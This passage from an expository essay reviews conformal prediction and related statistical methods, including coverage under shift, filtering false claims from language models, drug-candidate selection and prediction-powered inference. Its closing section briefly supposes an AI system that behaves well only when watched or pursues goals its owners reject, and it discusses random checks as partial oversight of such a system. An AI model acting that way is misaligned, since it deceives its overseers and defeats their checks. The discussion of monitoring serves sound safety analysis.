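| Photographs | By group | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Pooled | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | By group | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices | Pooled | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices | By group | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Voices | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

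Calibrating by group made the help less equal than pooled calibration did in all three tasks. In a later keynote, *Conformal Prediction*, Cresswell (2025) explained why with pictures of monkeys and ships. Raising coverage for a group that is hard to classify requires adding labels to its prediction sets, and lowering coverage for an easy group requires removing them. A set of three monkey labels helps a person less than a set with only a ship label. With group calibration, the estimated odds of a correct answer for photographs of older people were slightly lower than those of unaided participants, but the difference was not statistically significant.

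Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set size instead, but their results only partly support this. In the biography task, average-k sets had almost the same average size for men and women, yet the benefit from the sets was as unequal as under group calibration. The inequality ratios also have no error bars. If group calibration made no difference, it would still look worse in all three tasks about one time in eight, so the case against it also depends on the size of the differences and the plausible mechanism. The study is good evidence that equal coverage doesn't ensure fair decisions, but weaker evidence against reporting coverage by group, because Romano and colleagues had in mind a policymaker who could respond by collecting better data, and the participants could only pick an answer.

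### Data that change over time

Group calibration still assumes exchangeability. In Padova, Candès showed a slide with the question "Is my data exchangeable?" and asked whether eastern counties are representative of the others. They were in his random-split test, but on election night the east coast reports before the west coast.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone, from Eastern to Hawaiian, and shuffled them only within each zone. They used conformalized quantile regression (CQR) to predict Joe Biden's votes and tracked coverage over the most recent 300 counties. With a fixed error level, coverage fell well below 90% around the transitions between time zones. With their adaptive method, it stayed near 90% and varied no more than it would if misses occurred at random.

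The method adjusts the error level after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the level for case t, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The term errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises the level by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stops drifting only when about 10% of intervals miss.

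With no assumption about the data, the share of misses after T cases obeys

|(err₁ + … + err_T)/T − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ).

The proof relies on the level αₜ staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ drops below 0, the next interval contains every possible outcome, so it can't miss and αₜ rises. If αₜ goes above 1, the interval is empty, so it must miss and αₜ falls. Because αₜ stays in this range, the sum of all the adjustments is limited, and dividing that sum by Tγ gives the bound.

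With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/5 = 0.181 after 1,000 cases, which allows any miss rate from 0 to about 28%. For 3,000 counties the range is roughly 4% to 16%, and after 10,000 cases the bound falls to 0.018. The bound also doesn't restrict when the misses occur. Starting from α₁, the method could miss 23 times in a row before αₜ fell below zero, and its next interval would include every possible value. In Padova, Candès distinguished a minimum goal, containing the truth 90% of the time over the whole stream, from an ambitious one, a chance of about 90% at every step. The bound guarantees only the minimum goal, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as a weaker guarantee than ordinary coverage. For the ambitious goal, Gibbs and Candès had to assume a particular model in which the distribution changes slowly.

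The method performed much better in the tests than its worst case, but it learned each county's result before forecasting the next, whereas a newsroom has to forecast all the outstanding counties at once. Coverage also depends on the score used to measure error. When Gibbs and Candès forecast stock-market volatility, coverage stayed close to 90% if they divided each error by the predicted volatility, but swung widely if they used the raw error. Candès's other example in Padova, an American diagnostic model used on French patients, involves a single jump instead of a drift and calls for reweighting the calibration cases.

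### Filtering a language model's claims

A set of possible answers is of little use when the answer is a paragraph of advice. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that deletes doubtful claims instead. The method splits a language model's answer into separate claims and scores each one, for instance by prompting the model for its confidence. It uses calibration answers whose claims people have marked true or false, and finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim from each answer. It then applies the usual ranking rule to these cutoffs to choose one for new answers, so that at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim. With GPT-4, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on factual questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while keeping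 most of the claims.

The 90% is again an average. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), Cherian, Gibbs and Candès found that filtered biographies were substantially less likely to be correct when the subject was probably rare in the model's training data. They also found that the filter often deletes too much, because the scores are only weakly related to the truth.

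Candès illustrated the second problem in California in October 2025 with the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered that adults aged 50 and older typically get two doses, 2 to 6 months apart, once in a lifetime, and should consult a healthcare provider. At a fixed level of 90%, the filter removes nearly all of this answer. Cherian and colleagues' method instead chooses a level for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims. For the shingles question that level is 63%, and the filter keeps almost the whole answer.

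The lower level is useful only if it is accurate. Cherian and colleagues prove a form of calibration. Among similar questions, answers with a level between 70% and 80% are free of false claims 70% to 80% of the time. In their medical tests, the levels ranged from about 50% to 85%, and the observed frequencies matched them well. They also trained a better scoring rule, which raised the share of claims kept at the fixed 90% level from 24% to 39%.

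A reader with the 63% answer knows what the model suggests and that about 37 in 100 comparable answers contain at least one error. That is enough to prepare a question for a pharmacist, but it is a poor basis for skipping a second dose. The 90% version is safer mainly because an answer with no claims counts as correct. A clinic can also use the percentages to decide which answers a nurse should check first, since an answer at 55% needs checking more than one at 85%. But each percentage applies to the whole answer and doesn't identify the doubtful sentence. Candès's slide describes the goal as "hallucination removal with guarantees", which fits the 90% filter better, because at 63% the method mostly leaves the text unchanged and attaches a warning.

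*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests what happens when the calibration answers and the new ones come from different sources. The researchers calibrated a filtering cutoff on claims written by GPT-4, then applied it to another model's claims. Factuality could fall below the target, especially at the stricter levels. Some scoring rules were less affected by the mismatch, but they deleted many more true claims and behaved differently when the researchers switched models.

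The coverage guarantee can fail even for the same model on the same questions if the model's settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varies two settings across eight small language models and four datasets: the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Either change can alter the scores, so a test under the calibration settings substantially overstated reliability under others. Larger models may be less sensitive, but the theorem does not protect a company that changes these settings and keeps its old cutoff.

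Conformal methods can still be useful for language models when they narrow down where a person should look. In the 2025 keynote, Cresswell described the problem of finding the step where an AI agent's task went wrong. Early attempts to name the exact step were right about 9% of the time. Conformal sets of consecutive steps met their coverage target while leaving a human investigator 20–30% of the steps to read.

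### Bin Yu's alternative

The Berkeley statistician Bin Yu objects that conformal prediction starts too late, after someone has cleaned the data and chosen a model. In a lecture at Waterloo, *Veridical Data Science* (Yu, 2025), she described three student teams, each advised by a doctor, that cleaned the same records of children with head injuries under the same guidelines. Their choices changed the sensitivity of the resulting models by about 10%, similar to the variation from resampling the patients. A conformal interval built on one team's data does not account for the uncertainty from these cleaning choices.

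Yu's framework is called PCS, for predictability, computability and stability. To make intervals, it fits several kinds of model, discards those that predict badly on held-out data, and refits the rest on many resampled versions of the data. The spread of their predictions gives a first interval, and a common multiplier then widens or narrows all the intervals to reach the target coverage. This changes wide intervals more than narrow ones, whereas the constant margin in CQR changes every interval by the same amount.

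Yu reported that PCS and the conformal methods all reached their target coverage on 17 regression datasets, and that PCS intervals were about 20% narrower than the best conformal ones. PCS intervals also adapted to subgroups in Miami housing data where split conformal prediction fell short. *PCS-UQ* (2025), the accompanying paper, reports prediction sets about 20% smaller on six classification datasets. The full method can be slow. On one image benchmark, it cut the average set from 6.5 labels to 3.7 but took 350 minutes instead of 2. A faster approximation reached 4.2 labels in 3 minutes.

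Yu's group ran these comparisons. The regression datasets involved no uncertainty from data cleaning, so they don't test the part of PCS that differs most from conformal prediction. The main regression comparison included three conformal methods (split conformal, a version that scales errors by their predicted size, and a majority vote over several models) but not CQR. A follow-up method that combines PCS with quantile regression produced intervals 15% narrower than PCS's and 28% narrower than CQR's, which suggests that PCS intervals are roughly 15% narrower than CQR's.

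The two approaches are rivals, but they overlap. Yu's team showed that the multiplier amounts to a new conformity score, and that a modified PCS procedure has the usual coverage guarantee under exchangeability. Candès's followers could therefore adopt the model screening and resampling without losing that guarantee. Yu's own version relies on a similar condition, that the validation data are a good proxy for future data, and it would need its own correction for counties that report from east to west.

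## From predictions to reproducible discoveries made with AI

In a 2024 Quanta Magazine interview, Strogatz asked Candès about the reproducibility crisis, in which many published findings fail to reappear when other scientists repeat the work. Candès said its timing is no coincidence. Researchers now usually have an enormous dataset before they have a hypothesis, and their models can have billions of parameters. If they find nothing with one model, they adjust it or try another "until something clicks". If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a false finding, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one, even if nobody means to mislead.

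Candès said there is "nothing wrong with" this searching, but he wants statisticians to build "safeguards around the freedom" so that a good fraction of what researchers report is correct. His diagnosis fits genomics and machine learning better than experimental psychology, where the best-known failures came from small studies with simple models. But retrying makes results less reliable in small studies too, and the basic safeguard there is also to set aside some data that isn't used in any of the attempts.

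### The winner's curse in drug screening

Candès's main example is a drug company with a library of 400 or 500 million compounds. It can't test each one for binding to a disease target, so it uses a model to predict which will bind and tests the most promising in the laboratory. In his October 2025 lecture, Candès showed that when a conformal prediction set was built for every compound and those whose set contained only "active" were shortlisted, a nominal error of 1% became more than 30% among the selected compounds. He called this the winner's curse. Selection favours compounds that the model has overrated, so errors are more common on the shortlist than in the library.

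Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, report such an experiment on molecules screened against HIV, of which only 3% were active. At 99% confidence, more than 35% of the selected molecules were inactive, and at 90% confidence about 80% were. The second figure is so high because a batch of 1,000 molecules contains only about 30 active ones. The sets in this experiment were either "active" or "could be either", so every miss put an inactive molecule on the shortlist. A 10% miss rate therefore adds 100 inactive molecules, and even if the model found all 30 active ones, 100 of the 130 selected would be inactive. The coverage guarantee still holds, because most of the 1,000 molecules got the "could be either" set, which can't miss.

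### Conformal selection

Jin and Candès instead control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of selected compounds that turn out to be wrong. The user chooses a limit q for this rate and a threshold c that a compound's true affinity must exceed. The method then has four steps:

1. For each of n calibration compounds with known affinity Y, compute the score V = Y − μ̂(X), the true affinity minus the predicted one.
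2. For each of m new compounds, put the threshold in place of the unknown affinity: V̂ = c − μ̂(X).
3. Compute a conformal p-value, p = (1 + the number of calibration scores below V̂)/(n + 1).
4. Find the largest k for which at least k new compounds have p ≤ qk/m, and select those compounds. This rule is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995.

Suppose the threshold is 6 and the model predicts 8 for a new compound, 2 above the threshold. If 4 of 999 calibration compounds fell short of their predictions by more than 2, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Suppose also that there are 1,000 new compounds, q is 10%, and 50 compounds have p-values of 0.005 or less. The cutoff for k = 50 is 0.1 × 50/1,000 = 0.005, so the laboratory can test those 50, unless a longer list also qualifies. Any one compound has at most a 0.5% chance of both being inactive and getting a p-value that small.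 The expected number of mistakes among 1,000 compounds is therefore at most five, or 10% of the list of 50. The full proof must also account for the dependence among the p-values, which are all computed from the same calibration compounds.

Candès described this method to Strogatz with q set to 20%, meaning that 80% of the selected compounds should be of interest on average over repeated screenings. The share can be lower in a single shortlist, especially a short one. For a laboratory that has already decided to test its top 30 compounds, Candès presented a variant that estimates an upper limit on how many will fail, which was nine in his example. Another variant favours structurally diverse compounds.

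The method provides the safeguard Candès asked for, because researchers can try any number of models on the training data before using the calibration compounds. They lose the guarantee if they run several versions on the calibration data and keep the one with the longest shortlist. In *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, Choi (2026) similarly warns against choosing between procedures after comparing their selections.

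### When new compounds differ from old ones

The guarantee requires the tested compounds to be exchangeable with the new ones. In his lecture, Candès said this holds if chemists drew the tested compounds from the library without preference, but not if they favoured certain structures. His correction gives each calibration compound a weight w(x), which measures how much more common its features are among the new compounds than among the tested ones. A compound with weight 3 counts three times as much in the p-value as one with weight 1.

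Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, proved that a modified selection procedure controls the FDR if the weights are correct. They tested it on the HIV data by over-sampling molecules with high predicted activity for calibration. The FDR stayed within its targets of 10%, 20% and 50%, apart from random fluctuation, but they knew the correct weights because they had done the over-sampling themselves.

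A laboratory usually has to estimate the weights. Jin and Candès show that if the estimates are wrong by at most a factor of γ in either direction, the FDR is at most about γ²q. Errors of up to a factor of 1.5 could raise a 10% rate to 22.5%, and errors of up to a factor of 2 could raise it to 40%. In the lecture, Candès estimated the weights by choosing them so that the model's internal representations of the old compounds matched those of the new ones on average. He reported accurate FDR control on several datasets, including one of protein stability.

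Conformal selection performed worse in a test by another group, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *CrystalJev*, applied it to 25 models that predict whether a hypothetical crystal is stable. When they calibrated on early rounds of candidates and selected from later rounds, the FDR exceeded its target for 20 models, and the excess was significant for eight. With estimated weights, it was significant for 15. Using labels for between 100 and 500 randomly chosen candidates from the later rounds restored FDR control for all 25 models.

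Weighting also assumes that compounds with the same features are equally likely to be active in both pools. Choi studies a shift that can violate this assumption, in which inactive compounds become more common. If they make up 20% of the old data but 80% of the new pool, an unweighted method with a nominal FDR of 10% can have an actual FDR approaching 40%. Comparing new compounds only with known inactive ones avoids the problem, provided that inactive compounds get similar scores in both pools. But if few inactive compounds are known, the method may select nothing.

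Both papers suggest that a laboratory entering a new chemical family should test a random sample of its compounds, even though most will probably fail. These tests would use part of the budget that the model was supposed to save, but they would show how the model performs on that family.

### Correcting predictions with a few measurements

A random sample of true measurements can also correct an estimate made from AI predictions. According to the announcement of the Princeton lecture, which Lawrence circulated, such predictions are beginning to replace real data when the data are slow or costly to collect. Candès's example is estimating the share of the Amazon rainforest that has been cut down. A model can estimate forest loss on every parcel of land from satellite images, but experts can inspect only a few parcels. Averaging the model's predictions as though they were measurements would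 carry the model's bias into the result.

Prediction-powered inference removes the bias. Candès credits it to Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, who trace the estimator for an average back to survey sampling. With predictions Ŷ for N parcels and true values Y for n randomly chosen ones, the estimate is

T = mean(Ŷ₁, …, Ŷ_N) − mean(Ŷ₁ − Y₁, …, Ŷₙ − Yₙ).

The first term is the answer one would get by trusting the model, and the second is the model's average error on the inspected parcels. If the model reports an average loss of 12% but reads 3 points too low on those parcels, the corrected estimate is 15%. When the unlabelled parcels are separate from the inspected ones, the 95% confidence interval is

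T ± 1.96 √(σ²_error/n + σ²_prediction/N),

where σ_error is the spread (standard deviation) of the prediction errors and σ_prediction is the spread of the predictions.

Suppose there are 100 expert labels, the true outcomes have a spread of 10, and the prediction errors have a spread of 4. The labels alone give a standard error of 10/√100 = 1. With millions of predictions, the last term is negligible, so the standard error falls to 4/√100 = 0.4. Matching that with labels alone would take (10/0.4)² = 625 labels. With only 1,000 predictions, whose spread is 9, the 100 labels and the predictions together would be as precise as about 415 labels alone.

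The gain vanishes when the errors vary as much as the outcomes. If their spread were 12 instead of 4, using the predictions with 100 labels would give only the precision of 69 labels alone. A constant bias in the predictions does not affect the estimate because the second term removes it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data for which they already had the true values. The method needed 21 labels instead of 35 to establish that any deforestation had occurred in the Amazon between 2000 and 2015. It needed 316 instead of 799 in a study of protein structure, but 5,569 instead of 6,653 in one of health insurance, a saving of only 16%. When they treated the predictions as real data, the resulting interval missed the true value in every application.

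A later version, PPI++, uses the labels to decide how much weight to give the predictions, and its developers wrote that it always improves on using the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is true only when there are many labels. For normally distributed data with n labels, PPI++ does worse than the labels alone when the correlation between predictions and true values is below 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100.

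On his slide, Candès promised gold-standard results "no matter the AI bias". The estimate is unbiased for any model, but only if the inspected parcels are a random sample. If experts visit only parcels near roads, they measure the model's bias there, which may differ from its bias elsewhere. The basic method also needs a model trained on other data. For cases where no such model exists, Zrnic and Candès's *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduces a method that uses the same labels to train the model and to correct it. This gives narrower confidence intervals than setting some labels aside for training.

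### Choosing which cases to measure

If experts can inspect only a few parcels, it makes sense to send them where the model is unsure. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) give uncertain cases a higher probability of inspection, then divide each observed error by that case's probability. An inspected parcel that had a one-in-ten chance of selection then stands for ten parcels, which keeps the estimate unbiased. They report the same accuracy with far fewer labels than methods that ignore the model's uncertainty when choosing cases.

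Active inference works poorly when a model is confident and wrong. If a parcel has a 1% chance of inspection and the model misjudges it by 5 points, the error counts as 500 points before averaging. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes the resulting noisy estimates and wide intervals, and proposes more cautious sampling. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also call active inference brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy. They propose learning from the data how strongly the scores should influence the choice of cases.

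### Labelling a whole dataset

Sometimes researchers need a label for every item instead of an average. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method for keeping the share of wrong labels within a set limit, such as 5%, with 95% probability. A model labels every item and gives each one an uncertainty score. Experts then check a random sample, which gives an upper bound on the total error for each possible uncertainty cutoff. The method picks a cutoff that keeps this bound within the limit, and experts label every item with an uncertainty score at or above that cutoff.

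The table compares the PAC method with a simpler rule that sends an item to an expert whenever the model's uncertainty is 10% or more. The PAC method's savings are averages over 1,000 runs, and 95% of those runs had an error no higher than the one shown. The text labels come from GPT-4o and the image labels from the image classifier ResNet-152.

| Dataset | Expert labels saved, PAC | Error, PAC | Expert labels saved, fixed rule | Error, fixed rule | Error, AI alone |
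| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 59.6% | 4.7% | 60.3% | 3.2% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet v2 | 39.1% | 4.7% | 46.1% | 4.3% | 35.3% |
| Headlines on global warming | 28.1% | 4.6% | 62.5% | 10.1% | 24.8% |
| Misinformation | 18.1% | 3.8% | 50.4% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| Media bias | 13.8% | 4.1% | 17.8% | 3.0% | 37.7% |

The fixed rule saved more labels with less error on three of the five datasets, but its error exceeded the 5% limit on the other two. A researcher who doesn't yet have the true labels can't tell whether the fixed rule will exceed the limit on their dataset, so the advantage of PAC labelling is its guarantee on the error.

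The media-bias row also shows why the savings can be small. Under the fixed rule, GPT-4o labelled 17.8% of the articles, and its mistakes made up 3.0% of the whole dataset, so it mislabelled about 17% of the articles for which it had reported uncertainty below 10%. Combining GPT-4o with a second language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and learning which model to trust on each article raised the PAC saving from 13.8% to 41.6%.

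The 5% limit applies to the whole dataset, and experts may have labelled most of it. Someone who later studies only the articles labelled by AI will find a much higher error rate, for the same reason that a drug shortlist has a higher error rate than the full library.

### Synthetic data and the "scaling wall"

In the 2025 lecture, Candès put these methods under one thesis: "Thinking carefully about AI inputs and outputs yields more powerful, safer AI". Drug selection and labelling concern outputs. On the input side, he was worried about what he called a "scaling wall". According to his slide, more data made AI more powerful from 2020 to 2025, but from 2025 frontier AI "has exhausted internet data". He proposed using existing data more effectively, partly by having models write new training text.

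One method, EntiGraph, teaches a model the contents of a small collection of documents. It lists the people, things and ideas in each document and prompts a language model to describe how they are related. Training on the original documents alone lowered a small model's score on questions about them from 39.5% to 38.2%. In Candès's results, the score rose as the model trained on more of the text EntiGraph generated.

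A second method finds pairs of related web pages, trains a model to write one from the other, and adds the generated pages to the training data. This gave about 40% of the improvement that came from training on 20 times as much real data. The generated pages can include unsupported claims. In one of Candès's examples, a page about coffee houses in San Diego puts their number at just under 100, a figure that doesn't appear in the source text he showed beside it. He judged the method by the performance of the model trained on the expanded data, and presented no bound on how much of the generated text is false.

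The slide may well be right about a shortage of web text, but "wall" suggests that capability would stop improving, and AI systems continued to improve rapidly through 2026. One example is the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Xinhua reported in November. This progress is compatible with a shortage because developers have other ways to improve models. Candès's lecture included one example, a model called s1 that he and colleagues trained further on only 1,000 worked problems. Making it reason for longer before answering raised its score on a mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, without any new web text.

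### What "safer" means in the lecture

The input methods make models more capable, and the case for "safer" depends on the output methods. One of Candès's examples was an AI system that turns legal documents into code for an investment firm's compliance rules, and he asked how the firm would know that the code had no conversion errors. As in the Princeton examples, "safer" means protection against wrong outputs, not control over a system's aims. A system could be right on every question an expert checks and still pursue a goal its owners would reject.

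Random checks offer some protection against a system that behaves well only when watched. In PAC labelling, the model answers first and the experts draw their sample afterwards, so the model can't give better answers just on the items they will check. This works for a batch of labels, which can wait until the checks are complete. An AI agent that sends payments or deletes files may do harm before anyone checks its actions, and limiting what it can do requires other methods.
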